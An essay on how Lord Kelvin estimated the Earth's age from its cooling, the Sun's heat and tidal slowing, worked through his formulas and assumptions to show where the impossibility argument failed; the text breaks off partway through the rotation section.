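# Kelvin's Age of the Earth and What It Teaches About Arguments That Something Is Impossible

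## What was known about the age of the Earth when Kelvin took up the question?

In April 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told the Royal Society of Edinburgh that the Earth's crust had probably solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* he started from the fact that the ground gets hotter with depth, and worked out how long a once-molten planet would take to cool to its present state. Geologists now put the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion years, more than ten times his upper limit. Better data would not have closed the gap, because the same calculation with the best modern measurements still gives an age between 24 million and 96 million years, as the geophysicists England, Molnar and Richter point out in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007). Kelvin's mistake was in his simplified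 model of the Earth, and no one identified it in print for more than thirty years.

Kelvin's reasoning was an impossibility argument: an argument that something cannot happen, or cannot exceed a limit, because a model of the situation rules it out. People still argue this way, lately about what present designs of artificial intelligence can never do, and usually nobody can yet check the answer. In Kelvin's case we can. He set out his assumptions in print and later science settled the true age, so a modern reader can go through the argument and find the step that failed. (He received his title only in 1892, but historians tend to call him Kelvin for the whole of his life.)

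### Geologists and time

European scholars had long taken the age of the world from the Bible. The best-known estimate, Bishop Ussher's, placed the Creation in 4004 BC. Burchfield's *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (1975) traces how this chronology gave way during the eighteenth century, as naturalists found more changes in the fossil record than could have happened in a few thousand years. One of them, the Comte de Buffon, treated the Earth as a hot body losing its heat and arrived at an age of some 75,000 years. Kelvin used the same basic idea eighty-odd years later, with much better physics. Most geologists after Buffon did not follow him. They thought the Earth was older and saw no need to estimate its age.

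In Britain this attitude went back to James Hutton, a Scottish farmer and physician who presented his theory in 1785 and published it three years later. Hutton thought that the land was constantly wearing away and that rivers carried the debris to the sea, where it settled and hardened into rock. In time, heat from below raised the rock into new land, which wore away in turn. So slow a cycle implies an enormous past, but in *Theory of the Earth* Hutton left its length open. Time, he wrote, "is to nature endless and as nothing". From shells in solid rock he inferred a period "extremely remote, though far from being precisely ascertained". He closed by saying that we find "no vestige of a beginning, no prospect of an end", a sentence geologists quoted for a century. Many readers took him to mean that the Earth was eternal. Burchfield thinks they misread him, and that Hutton accepted that there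 had been a beginning but held that no trace of it remained in the rocks.

Charles Lyell developed Hutton's outlook into a doctrine in his *Principles of Geology*, which began to appear in 1830. Lyell held that geologists should explain past changes by causes they can see at work today and, in the strict version, by causes acting at today's intensity. William Whewell, who opposed the idea, named it uniformitarianism in an 1832 review. He sided with the catastrophists, who believed that upheavals far more violent than any on record had shaped the Earth.

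The dispute depended on how old the Earth was. A single gigantic flood might carve a valley, but so might an ordinary stream given enough time. In the 1850 edition of *Principles of Geology*, Lyell argued that early geologists could never have discovered the uniformity of nature while they believed the world to be young, because a short history would have forced them to suppose violent events. Yet he acknowledged that the imagination was "fatigued and overpowered" by the effort to conceive the time that Hutton's theory required.

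According to Burchfield, uniformitarianism became the dominant view in Britain only after 1850, so Kelvin attacked it close to the height of its influence. Lyell was careful to describe time as "indefinite" or "inconceivably vast", but some of his followers called it "infinite". Lyell's view of the Earth made it hard to be more precise, because a planet that has always been in much the same condition has no starting point from which to count.

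Geologists also had no method for giving dates in years. They could put strata in order, since younger layers normally lie on top of older ones, and they could match layers in different places by their fossils. To work out how long the layers took to form, they needed to know how fast sediment accumulates, and by mid-century some had begun to measure how much mud the great rivers carry. But to get an age from a rate of erosion, they also had to make assumptions about whether the rate had stayed constant, whether the sediment spread over the whole sea floor or piled up in a strip along the coast, and how much of the record had vanished. Burchfield notes that the results varied widely depending on where the sediment was assumed to settle. Charles Darwin's one attempt at such a calculation, in 1859, went badly. The Scottish geologist Archibald Geikie (1902) still wrote in his textbook that "no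 reliable standard seems to be available" for measuring these periods.

In 1867 Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay, who had just lectured on the history of Scotland's landscape, how much time he allowed for that history. Ramsay could suggest no limit. When Kelvin asked whether he would accept a billion years, he said he certainly would, and he also accepted ten billion. Ramsay was right to think that more time had passed than Kelvin would allow, but he had no measurement to support either figure.

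### Kelvin and the waste of energy

Kelvin came to the question from the theory of heat. He was born in Belfast in 1824, the son of a mathematics professor, and entered Glasgow College at ten. In the summer of 1840 he read Joseph Fourier's *Théorie analytique de la chaleur*, an 1822 treatise on how heat spreads through solids. According to *William Thomson* (Smith, 2004), he then told his father that the professor of mathematics at Edinburgh was mistaken in his criticisms of Fourier. His first published paper grew out of that dispute. At 22 he was professor of natural philosophy, as physics was then called, at Glasgow.

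Fourier's equation predicts how temperature differences in a solid even out, indefinitely into the future. When the equation is run backwards, the differences sharpen, and for some temperature patterns the solution breaks down at a definite date in the past, with no solution for any earlier time. This particularly struck Kelvin, who published a test for such patterns in 1844 and concluded that the solid's state at that date must have been a true starting point, which no earlier natural process could have produced. His conclusion was a little stronger than the mathematics supports, since the breakdown rules out only an earlier history in which heat moved solely as Fourier's equation describes. Still, it suggested a way to date the Earth, and Kelvin made it the subject of his inaugural dissertation at Glasgow in 1846, proposing that a complete survey of underground temperatures might reveal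 when the planet began to cool. His biographer says that he burned the manuscript the same day.

Meanwhile Kelvin was helping to found thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. An engine produces work as heat passes from a hot boiler to a cool condenser. If the same heat leaks through a metal wall from the hot side to the cold, it produces no work, and Kelvin wondered where the lost work had gone. In 1847 he heard James Joule argue that work and heat convert into one another at a fixed rate, a claim he took several years to accept fully. By 1851 he had concluded, consistent with Joule's principle, that the energy still exists but in a form from which nobody can recover the work.

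The next year he drew the general lesson in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*. Friction dissipates energy, and so does the flow of heat from hot to cold. Every natural process therefore uses up some of a limited stock of useful energy. At the end of the paper Kelvin concluded that the Earth must have been unfit for human beings to live on at some finite time in the past, and that it will be so again, unless there had been operations impossible under the laws that govern "the known operations going on at present". This exception leaves room for a law or process that physicists had yet to discover.

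His contemporaries looked for loopholes too. Martin Meisel writes in BRANCH, an online history of the nineteenth century, that the engineer Macquorn Rankine replied within months. Rankine suggested that radiant heat might reflect off the outer limits of the medium that fills space and gather again at certain points, hot enough to rekindle dead stars. He soon dropped the idea.

Wherever people dug deep enough, they found that the rock got warmer, so heat must be flowing up and out of the Earth. Kelvin reasoned that either the planet was cooling or something inside it was using up a store of fuel to generate the heat. Lyell had suggested a way to renew the fuel. Underground chemical reactions might release heat, the heat might drive electric currents, and the currents might separate the chemicals so that they could react again. Kelvin compared this scheme to a self-winding clock whose inventor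 expects it to go for ever. Hutton's cycle of erosion and uplift had a similar flaw. In *The Age of the Earth* (*Scientific American*, 2012), the chemist Paul Braterman compares it to a perpetual motion machine, because the cycle works against friction with no visible source of energy.

In 1862 Kelvin called it certain that the Earth had less volcanic energy than a thousand years before, just as a warship has less gunpowder after five hours of firing. He thought it far more likely, but not certain, that eruptions had been more violent in the past, because a shrinking store can still release energy at a steady rate. He also rejected the catastrophists' idea of upheavals that destroyed all life at once, and recommended a "middle path". He was firmest against the strict uniformitarians, saying it was "impossible" that a theory of unchanging sun and storms over a million years could be "wholly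 true".

Kelvin was right that the Earth could not have stayed unchanged forever, and later physics has not overturned that conclusion. But an argument from dissipation shows only that the past has a limit, not whether that limit is a hundred million years or a hundred billion. In 1865, in *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted*, Kelvin described his opponents as assuming "millions of millions of years" of nearly constant conditions. A very rough estimate of heat loss was enough to refute a figure that large. To estimate the Earth's actual age, he needed to know how fast it loses heat, and for that he needed a model of its interior.

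### How heat moves

Heat can move through a body by conduction or convection. In conduction, heat passes through a material that stays still, as when the handle of a metal spoon warms up in a cup of tea. In convection, the hot material moves and carries its heat with it, as when water at the bottom of a pan warms and rises, and cooler water sinks to replace it.

The geothermal gradient is the rate at which temperature rises with depth below the Earth's surface. Kelvin adopted the accepted rough average of one degree Fahrenheit for every 50 feet, or about 36 degrees Celsius per kilometre, although readings ranged from one degree in 110 feet to one degree in 15 feet. The gradient determines how fast heat flows outwards. In a given rock, doubling the gradient doubles the flow.

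Thermal diffusivity measures how fast a temperature difference spreads through a material by conduction. The better a material conducts heat and the less heat it needs to warm up, the higher its diffusivity. The time heat needs to conduct across a distance is roughly the square of that distance divided by the diffusivity.

The time that cooling takes to reach a given depth grows with the square of that depth, and a simple argument explains why. Suppose a hot block has a cold surface, and the cooling has to reach twice as deep. Twice as much material must lose its heat. The same temperature difference is also spread over twice the distance, so the gradient is half as steep and heat flows out half as fast. Because there is twice as much heat to remove at half the rate, the cooling takes four times as long.

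England and his colleagues illustrate this in American Scientist with a roast turkey that goes straight from an oven at 180 °C into an ideal freezer at −20 °C. After 5 minutes the cold has reached about 1 centimetre into the meat, and everything deeper is still at oven temperature. The cold takes 20 minutes to reach 2 centimetres. The temperature gradient near the skin falls from 20 degrees per millimetre after 5 minutes to 10 degrees per millimetre after 20 minutes. Someone who found a turkey in the freezer and measured a gradient of 5 degrees per millimetre could therefore infer that it had been there for 80 minutes. Because the gradient only halves when the age quadruples, a small error in the gradient produces a proportionally larger error in the age.

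The time conduction takes grows with the square of the distance. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth. The centre is some 64 times deeper, so conduction would take around 400 billion years to draw on the heat there. If heat in the Earth moves by conduction alone, nearly all of it is too deep to escape within 100 million years, and the gradient at the surface depends on a thin outer layer.

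The rule applies only to conduction. Hot material that can flow, even very slowly, can carry heat up from depths that conduction would not reach in the planet's lifetime.

### Main events, 1862 to 1956

- 1862: Kelvin publishes his estimate of the Earth's age from its cooling, and a new estimate of the Sun's age.
- 1868: Kelvin lectures on geological time to the Geological Society of Glasgow.
- 1869: Thomas Henry Huxley replies to him in London.
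- 1895: John Perry publishes his criticism of Kelvin's calculation in *Nature*.
- 1897: Kelvin lowers his estimate to between 20 million and 40 million years.
- 1899: The American geologist Thomas Chrowder Chamberlin publishes his reply.
- 1903: Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde report that radioactive decay releases heat.
- 1904: Ernest Rutherford lectures on radium and the Earth's age with Kelvin in the audience.
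- 1907: Kelvin dies.
- 1956: Clair Patterson publishes an age for the Earth of about 4.55 billion years.

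## How did Kelvin calculate the age of the Earth?

Kelvin wanted to date the moment when the surface of a once-molten Earth became solid. The idea of a molten start came from the philosopher Leibniz, and Kelvin kept Leibniz's Latin name for the hardened state, *consistentior status*. The calculation leaves out anything earlier, including however long the Earth stayed liquid, so in this dispute "the age of the Earth" means the age of its solid crust.

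Kelvin used the same method as for the turkey in the freezer. He calculated when the Earth began cooling from its starting temperature, its diffusivity and its present temperature gradient. The mathematics takes up two or three of the thirteen pages of his 1862 paper, and he used much of the rest to defend the assumptions about the Earth that it depends on.

### The model

Kelvin modelled the Earth as a cooling half-space, a uniform solid that has one flat surface and extends downwards without end. The solid starts at the same high temperature throughout. Its surface then drops at once to today's ground temperature and stays there, while heat from below escapes through it by conduction.

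Kelvin defended two simplifications in his calculation, that the Earth's surface is flat and that it cooled by thousands of degrees in an instant. He found that on a globe 8,000 miles across, the cooling would not be noticeable below a depth of 568 miles even after 1,000 million years, so the curve of the surface hardly matters. Lava in the open air forms a crust that people can walk on within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and after a year its condition is practically the same as if the surface had cooled instantly.

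Inside the solid, the temperature obeys Fourier's equation:

∂v/∂t = k ∂²v/∂x²

Here v is the temperature at depth x and time t, and k is the thermal diffusivity. (Kelvin called k the conductivity, "measured in terms of the thermal capacity of the unit of bulk", which is the same quantity.) The left side is how fast the temperature changes at a given depth. The right side is proportional to the curvature of the graph of temperature against depth. Where the graph curves, the heat arriving from below differs from the heat leaving above, so the rock warms or cools. The two flows are equal where the graph is straight, and the temperature there stays constant.

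Kelvin used a solution that Fourier had found for a similar case. In that case, a solid extends forever in all directions and starts with one half hot and the other half cold. Heat flows across the plane between the halves, but by symmetry the plane stays at the average of their temperatures, just as if something held it there. Kelvin treated that plane as the Earth's surface and the hot half as the Earth, and ignored the cold half. Eremenko (2021), in *Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth*, derives the formula the same way, adding an imaginary mirror-image half that starts as far below the surface temperature as the Earth starts above it.

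At depth x, the solution gives a temperature gradient of

dv/dx = V / √(πkt) × e^(−x²/4kt)

At the surface x is zero and the last factor equals one, which leaves

G = V / √(πkt)

G is the geothermal gradient at the surface, in degrees Fahrenheit per foot. V is the difference between the Earth's starting temperature and its surface temperature, in degrees Fahrenheit. The diffusivity k is in square feet per year, and t is the number of years since cooling began. Turned round to give the time, the formula becomes

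t = V² / (πkG²)

√(πkt) is roughly the thickness of the layer that has cooled. G is the gradient that would result if the whole temperature difference were spread evenly across that layer.

### Kelvin's numbers

Kelvin needed values for G, k and V. For the gradient G, he used the accepted average of one degree Fahrenheit per 50 feet, but warned that observers had measured too few places to establish a fair average for the whole Earth.

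The diffusivity, k, came from readings of thermometers that James David Forbes, professor of natural philosophy at Edinburgh, had sunk into three kinds of rock in and near the city. Burchfield dates Kelvin's part in this work to 1849. Summer warmth and winter cold travel down into the ground as waves, which weaken and arrive later with depth at a rate that depends on the diffusivity. From the readings, Kelvin had calculated a k of about 400 square feet a year for rock of average quality.

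Nobody could measure the starting temperature, so Kelvin reasoned that if the Earth solidified at much the same temperature throughout, that temperature must have been the melting point of rock. He used 7,000 °F (about 3,900 °C), which was close to what people generally assumed, and also tried 10,000 °F as "an extremely high estimate". England and his colleagues, in American Scientist, trace the lower value to melting experiments, but Kelvin cited no experiments for it in 1862.

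With k at 400, the square root of πk is 35.4, and the formula becomes G = V / (35.4 √t). Putting in 7,000 °F and one degree in 50 feet gives

√t = 7,000 × 50 / 35.4 ≈ 9,890

and squaring that gives about 98 million years. With 10,000 °F the square root of t is about 14,100, and the age comes to 200 million years. These are the two figures that Kelvin printed. (Eremenko works the first case in metric units and prints 92 million years, but the inputs he lists give 97 million.)

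The result is easy to check. If the temperature rises by one degree every 50 feet, it rises by 7,000 degrees over 350,000 feet, or about 66 miles. Kelvin was in effect calculating how long conduction takes to cool a layer of rock that thick, which is about a hundred million years for ordinary rock.

Kelvin also used the formula to reject a rival explanation of underground heat. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had suggested that the solar system once passed through a hotter region of space, and that the ground is still losing the warmth it gained there. Kelvin calculated that, to leave today's gradient, a passage between 1,250 and 5,000 years ago would have required a region 25 to 50 °F warmer than the Earth's surface is now. Human history rules that out. A passage more than 20,000 years ago would have required an excess of over 100 °F, enough to destroy animal and vegetable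 life, and the earlier the passage, the greater the excess. Kelvin told the geologists that a molten start, with the highest temperature of all, allowed them the most time.

Kelvin's model also implied that the temperature gradient was steeper in the past. In the 7,000 °F case, it would have been 2 °F per foot after 10,000 years, a tenth of a degree per foot after 4 million, and a fiftieth after 100 million. Kelvin concluded that heat from below could not have affected the general climate after the first 10,000 years, although it might have affected plant roots for 3 or 4 million. A steeper gradient also pointed to more volcanic activity, and he suggested that great sheets of basalt and violently twisted strata might be evidence of this. Such evidence supports his case against the uniformitarians because it fits a cooling Earth, but not his date, because it would fit an Earth that had been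 cooling for billions of years equally well.

### From 98 million to a range of 20 to 400 million

Kelvin presented 98 million years as a rough estimate. He expected no "very precise or satisfactory results" from underground temperatures, because too many local influences disturb them. The three Edinburgh rocks differed so much in diffusivity that his figures could fall to nearly half or rise by rather more than half, depending on which rock he used. He also wrote that physicists were "very ignorant" of how heat changes the conductivity and specific heat of rock, and of rock's latent heat, the heat that molten rock releases as it solidifies.

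He therefore allowed wide limits. If the Earth had solidified less than 20 million years ago, he wrote, there would be more heat underground than there is. If it had solidified more than 400 million years ago, the gradient would be lower than any that had been observed. He gave no working for either limit, but the formula roughly reproduces them. With 7,000 °F and his average diffusivity, an age of 20 million years implies a gradient of one degree in 23 feet, more than twice the accepted average. An age of 400 million years implies one degree in 101 feet, close to the lowest reading of one in 110.

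Kelvin's paper gives the lower limit as 20 million years, as does Davies (2007) in *Thermal Evolution of the Mantle*. Some later accounts, including the American Scientist article, give 24 million. They may be confusing the lower limit with Kelvin's last estimate, which Davies gives as 24 million years and which Kelvin published in 1899 after narrowing the range.

The formula squares both the starting temperature and the gradient, so doubling the starting temperature or halving the gradient makes the age four times greater. Halving the diffusivity only doubles the age. The table shows the ages calculated from several sets of inputs. The first six rows use values that Kelvin considered or values close to them, and the last two use modern ones.

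| Starting temperature above surface | Diffusivity (sq ft per year) | Gradient | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 °F | 400 | 1 °F in 50 ft | 98 million |
| 10,000 °F | 400 | 1 °F in 50 ft | 200 million |
| 7,000 °F | 200 | 1 °F in 50 ft | 195 million |
| 7,000 °F | 400 | 1 °F in 15 ft | 9 million |
| 7,000 °F | 400 | 1 °F in 110 ft | 470 million |
| 10,000 °F | 400 | 1 °F in 110 ft | 960 million |
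| 2,340 °F (1,300 °C) | 340 | 1 °F in 91 ft | 43 million |
| 2,340 °F (1,300 °C) | 340 | 1 °F in 122 ft | 76 million |

The sixth row shows that the model could yield more than 400 million years. Kelvin seems to have used the lowest observed gradient but kept the starting temperature at 7,000 °F. Raising the temperature to 10,000 °F as well gives 960 million years, and also choosing the least diffusive of the Edinburgh rocks gives about 1.5 billion. He had reason not to go so far, since he thought 10,000 °F extremely high and the lowest reading from one district is a poor guide to the whole planet. His limits mark the range he thought probable. But even with every input set to favour the geologists, the model gives only a third of the true age.

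Kelvin's calculation gives an even younger Earth with modern inputs. Davies puts the temperature of the upper mantle, the hot rock below the crust, at 1,300 °C, and the usual gradient in deep mines and boreholes at 15 to 20 °C per kilometre. Most models of the outer Earth use a diffusivity of about one square millimetre per second, according to Whittington, Hofmeister and Nabelek's *Temperature-dependent thermal diffusivity of the Earth's crust and implications for magmatism*. That is about 340 square feet a year, so Kelvin's 400 was close. His starting temperature was three times the modern value, which alone would make the age nine times too great. But his gradient was about twice the modern value, which alone would make the age three to six times too small. The two errors largely cancelled, which is partly why his central figure is just above the 24 to 96 million years that England and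 his colleagues get from modern values.

To reach 4.5 billion years by changing only one input, Kelvin would have needed a starting temperature of about 47,500 °F, an average gradient of one degree in 340 feet, or a diffusivity 46 times lower than he measured. Davies calculates that if the Earth had cooled by conduction alone for 4.5 billion years, the gradient today would be about a tenth of that measured in mines and boreholes. The fault therefore has to be in the model.

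### What Kelvin assumed

The model assumes that the Earth's interior is solid, that heat moves through it only by conduction, that rock has the same thermal properties at every depth, and that nothing inside the Earth generates heat. Kelvin argued at length for the solid interior and more briefly against an internal source of heat. He assumed uniform thermal properties because he had nothing better to use. He did not argue separately that heat moves only by conduction, apparently because he thought this followed from the interior being solid.

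Kelvin knew that the assumption of uniform properties was doubtful, because he had measured rocks near the surface and was applying the result to rock at thousands of degrees. Whittington and his colleagues note that both conductivity and diffusivity fall as crustal rock heats up, so the assumption is wrong in detail. Geophysicists still often make it because measurements at high temperatures used to be very uncertain. The error could shift the age noticeably, but to explain the discrepancy, diffusivity would have to fall roughly 46-fold through the whole cooled layer.

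Kelvin was more careful about internal heat than his reputation suggests. He accepted that the Earth might be using up chemical fuel and not getting colder. Lyell's scheme for renewing that fuel broke the laws of thermodynamics, but a slowly shrinking supply did not, so Kelvin had to find a different objection to that idea.

Kelvin doubted that chemical action explained the Earth's internal heat, because the temperature rises with depth everywhere. If only a few districts had been warm underground, he wrote, local chemical action would have been a reasonable explanation, and he thought it probably did affect volcanoes. But to warm the whole Earth, something like a slow combustion would have to be going on beneath the entire surface, moving inwards as it exhausted each layer. He called this "extremely improbable", though not "absolutely impossible". He thought the "less hypothetical view"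 was that the Earth is a warm, chemically inert body that is simply cooling, and that this view was therefore "clearly to be preferred in the present state of science".

This is an argument from simplicity, and a fair one given what Kelvin knew. But it shows only that chemical heating was the less likely of the explanations then available. It could not show that nothing else was heating the Earth, as Kelvin conceded with the words "present state of science." In a footnote dated 1883, he added that tides in the Earth's interior would also produce heat by friction if the Earth were partly viscous.

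### The case for a solid Earth

Most geologists in 1862 believed that the Earth was liquid inside a crust about 30 to 100 miles thick, which made volcanoes easy to explain. Kelvin's calculation would not work for such an Earth, because his model begins with a planet that is already solid. A liquid interior could circulate and bring heat up from below while the crust cooled on top of it.

Kelvin raised this objection himself and gave two answers. The first was that one could adapt the mathematics to a globe that freezes gradually from the outside in, once experiments had measured the latent heat of rock and its thermal properties near melting. He expected the change to make little difference unless the latent heat turned out to be very large. His main answer was that the Earth had become solid throughout, or at least through the whole of the layer that had once been molten, before its surface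 began to cool.

To show this he started with an ocean of molten rock under an open sky. It did not matter to him whether the liquid reached the centre or lay 50 or 100 miles deep over a solid core. If molten rock shrinks as it cools, convection keeps the whole ocean turning over, and Kelvin thought convection moved heat through a fluid far more effectively than conduction. He called the resulting state "convective equilibrium of temperature". In that state the liquid is hotter at depth, but only because the pressure is greater there, just as air heats up when compressed in a bicycle pump.

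Next he asked where such an ocean would freeze first. Pressure raises the melting point of any substance that shrinks on freezing and lowers that of water, which expands. His brother James Thomson had predicted this effect, and Kelvin had confirmed it in water. So in molten rock, both the temperature and the freezing point would rise with depth. The bottom would freeze first if the freezing point rose faster than the temperature, and the top would freeze first if it rose more slowly. Kelvin admitted that nobody had the measurements to tell which was the case.

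Kelvin got around this using experiments by the German chemist Gustav Bischof, who had found that granite, slate and trachyte (a volcanic rock) shrink by about 20 per cent when they solidify. Solid rock would then be much denser than the liquid beneath it. A crust 50 or 100 feet thick would be too weak to support itself across a planet. It would crack within minutes, liquid would pour out over it, and the pieces would sink. So even if freezing began at the top, the solid would collect at the bottom.

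Kelvin thought the Earth had solidified unevenly. Patches of crust might float for a while, kept up by bubbles trapped in the rock or by liquid that had become as stiff as mortar. They would thicken, sink and pile up into a honeycombed skeleton, until it came close enough to the surface for new crust to bridge the remaining pools of lava. Liquid left in the cavities would keep rising, and he thought this was enough to explain earthquakes, upheavals and volcanic eruptions without a liquid interior.

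The argument depends heavily on Bischof's experiments. Kelvin wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had questioned the results, but he also called for more experiments to check them and to find out how iron behaves. If rock expanded on freezing, as water does, a crust would float and thicken like ice on a pond, and the Earth would be as the geologists believed.

Kelvin had separate evidence from the tides that the Earth's interior was not liquid. The Moon and Sun pull on the solid Earth as well as on the sea. If the Earth were a thin shell filled with liquid, the ground would rise and fall almost as much as the water, and there would be little tide at the shore. A few days before presenting the cooling paper, Kelvin sent the Royal Society of London a study concluding that the Earth as a whole is certainly more rigid than a solid glass globe of the same size, and probably more rigid than steel.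 This evidence did not depend on his argument from the way rock freezes. William Hopkins, who had coached him in mathematics at Cambridge, had also argued against a liquid interior for years.

Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a hot liquid, but his mathematics applies only to a solid. In his 1862 paper, he states this objection plainly, calls it "plausible", and spends the last five pages answering it. His calculation starts after the liquid stage. Some historians still think he evaded the problem. *Religious assumptions in Lord Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age* (2011) accuses him of a basic contradiction that he never admitted, which is unfair to the 1862 paper.

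The same critic makes a better point that very little of the Earth's heat escapes through the crust, and argues that Kelvin would have found a much greater age had he counted all the heat the Earth contains. Kelvin's own figures support this. According to the appendix to Thomson's 1865 note, the heat the Earth now loses in a year would warm a mass of rock the size of the Earth by about one two-millionth of a degree Celsius. Loss at that rate for 4.5 billion years would cool the whole planet by about 2,400 °C, less than the 3,900 °C he had assumed it started with. But in the cooling half-space, the Earth has lost only about 3 per cent of its original heat in 98 million years.

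In his 1865 note, Kelvin considered a much longer span of 20,000 million years. He calculated that the Earth would lose more than enough heat in that time to melt the planet, and declared that no probable hypothesis, "internal fluidity" included, could support the idea that the crust had stayed unchanged for so long. He was right about that span, but he did not consider how a fluid interior would affect his estimate of 98 million years.

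Yet Kelvin had described the necessary process, convection, in his 1862 paper. He attributed the stirring of the molten Earth to "the extreme slowness of true thermal conduction" and the overriding influence of "great currents" in a fluid. He confined those currents to the time before the Earth solidified because he assumed that solid rock does not move. His former assistant John Perry challenged that assumption in 1895.

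## Why did the Sun and the Earth's rotation seem to confirm Kelvin's answer?

Kelvin also argued that the Sun could not have shone for much more than 100 million years, and that the Earth's rotation is slowing, so the planet cannot have gone on in its present state for 1,000 million years. In *On Geological Time*, a lecture to the Geological Society of Glasgow in February 1868, he presented both arguments alongside his cooling calculation and said that he was driven "in every way" to limit the history of life on Earth to some such period as 100 million years. Anyone who doubted his assumptions about underground heat now had to explain why the astronomical arguments seemed to lead to the same answer.

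### What keeps the Sun hot

Physicists had little reason to ask what supplied the Sun's energy until they accepted, around the middle of the nineteenth century, that energy is conserved. The French physicist Claude Pouillet had already measured in 1838 how much sunlight reaches the Earth, which is enough to work out the Sun's total output. *Concerning Energy* (Erber, 2019) gives that output as about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so each kilogram has to supply about 6,100 joules a year on average.

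Chemical burning could not sustain the Sun's output for long. Hydrogen burning in oxygen releases about 16 million joules per kilogram of the mixture, so a Sun made entirely of it would burn out in about 2,600 years. Kelvin estimated 3,000 years for the most energetic chemical reaction he knew of.

Kelvin first thought meteors supplied the Sun's heat. According to *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016), the German physician Robert Mayer had calculated that an asteroid falling into the Sun gives off 4,600 to 9,200 times as much heat as the same mass of burning coal. In 1854 Kelvin, who did not yet know of Mayer's work, proposed that a swarm of meteors was spiralling into the Sun from inside the Earth's orbit. On this theory the Sun could hardly have shone for much more than 32,000 years. He gave it up because such a dense swarm would have slowed comets passing close to the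 Sun, and astronomers saw no sign of that.

Kelvin turned instead to Hermann von Helmholtz's 1854 theory that the Sun's heat came from gravitational contraction, the release of heat as a body shrinks under its own weight. In this theory, the Sun's material was once spread widely through space and grew hot as it fell together. Kelvin thought that most of the heat dated from this collapse and that the Sun had been cooling and shrinking ever since. The new theory made the Sun hundreds of times older than the old one had, though the measurements of sunlight had not changed.

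### The estimate

The gravitational energy released when a widely scattered cloud gathers into a uniform ball is

E = (3/5) × GM² / R

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M is the mass of the ball and R its radius. For the Sun this comes to about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun radiates about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the supply would last 19 million years. Kelvin got 20 million, because Pouillet's measurement of sunlight was about a tenth too low. Bahcall (2000), in *How the Sun Shines*, gives Kelvin's answer as 30 million years, which is roughly what the formula yields without the factor of 3/5.

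Kelvin knew that the Sun must be denser towards its centre, which means that more energy was released as it formed than if its density were uniform. In Kragh's example, where the density falls off with the square of the distance from the centre, the heat is two-thirds greater. Helmholtz did not make another correction, which reduces the energy the Sun could have radiated. A shrinking ball of gas keeps half of the released energy as heat and can radiate only the other half.

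Kelvin published his limits on the Sun's age in "On the Age of the Sun's Heat", in *Macmillan's Magazine* in March 1862, a few weeks before he presented the cooling paper. He estimated that the Sun began with at least 10 million years' supply of heat, and possibly 50 or 100 million if its centre was dense enough. He concluded that the Sun had most probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years, and almost certainly for less than 500 million.

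Kelvin had to accept that matter in the Sun behaves very differently from matter in a laboratory. If it held heat as water does, the Sun would cool by 1.4 °C a year. If it also contracted on cooling as glass does, the Sun's diameter would shrink by one per cent every 860 years, which astronomers would almost certainly have noticed. He therefore supposed that the Sun's material holds between 10 and 10,000 times as much heat per degree as water does. This range allowed for a thousandfold uncertainty about the properties of solar matter, but he made no similar allowance for an unknown store of energy in the Sun.

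Kelvin did mention the possibility of an unknown source of energy. The article ends by warning that sunlight will not support life on Earth far into the future, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". This contradicts Erber's claim that a new form of energy apparently did not occur to Kelvin. Strictly, though, the reservation covers only the Sun's future. Kelvin made no reservation as explicit about the Earth's cooling, although Ernest Rutherford applied the phrase to the Earth in his 1904 lecture on radium.

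Kelvin argued by elimination that the Sun's heat came from gravity. He wrote that the only other conceivable natural explanation was "chemical action", which was far too weak. James Croll, a self-taught Scottish geologist, replied in 1878 that the physicists' failure to conceive of another source did not prove that there was none. He proposed a collision between two fast-moving bodies, which could have given the Sun 50 million or 800 million years of heat, depending on the speed he chose. Kelvin thought such a collision extremely improbable.

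By 1887, when he lectured on *The Sun's Heat* at the Royal Institution in London, Kelvin had grown more confident and tightened his limit. He calculated that the Sun's surface must sink by 35 metres a year to maintain its output. The Sun's radius is nearly 700,000 kilometres, so no telescope of the time could have detected the change. The American astronomer Samuel Langley had meanwhile reported that sunlight was 1.7 times as strong as Pouillet had found, which reduced Helmholtz's 20 million years to 12 million. Allowing for a dense interior and for changes in the Sun's brightness, Kelvin now called it "exceedingly rash" to assume more than 20 million years of past sunlight. Langley's value was more than 50 per cent too high, so part of the tightening came from a bad measurement.

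### The slowing Earth

Kelvin's rotation argument began with the tides. The Moon's pull raises bulges in the oceans, and friction shifts them from the positions they would otherwise take. The Moon's pull on the displaced bulges acts against the Earth's spin, an effect Kelvin compared to a friction strap around the equator. As a result, the day gradually lengthens and the Moon drifts away from the Earth.

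Kelvin could not calculate how quickly the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation from the tides themselves, because nobody had good enough data, so he used the Moon's motion instead. Old eclipse records, including one from Babylon in 721 BC, implied that the Moon was speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had attributed all of this acceleration to slow changes in the Earth's orbit. In 1853 the astronomer John Couch Adams found an error that halved the effect Laplace had calculated, and about 1866 Charles Delaunay suggested that the rest was due to the Earth's rotation slowing down, since the Moon seems to move faster when it is timed by lengthening days. Adams, Kelvin and the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait worked out that the Earth would fall 22 seconds behind a perfect clock in a century.

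Kelvin extended this rate into the past. A spinning planet bulges at the equator, and a faster spin produces a bigger bulge. If the Earth had solidified when it was turning much faster, it should have kept the larger bulge it had then. The table applies his rate to three dates. The Earth's radius is now about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles, and the last column assumes that this difference grows in proportion to the centrifugal force.

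| Time since the Earth solidified | Speed of rotation then | Centrifugal force then | Bulge that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 1.4 per cent faster | 1.03 times today's | 22 km |
| 1,000 million years | one-seventh faster | 1.3 times today's | 28 km |
| 10,000 million years | 2.4 times as fast | 5.7 times today's | 120 km |

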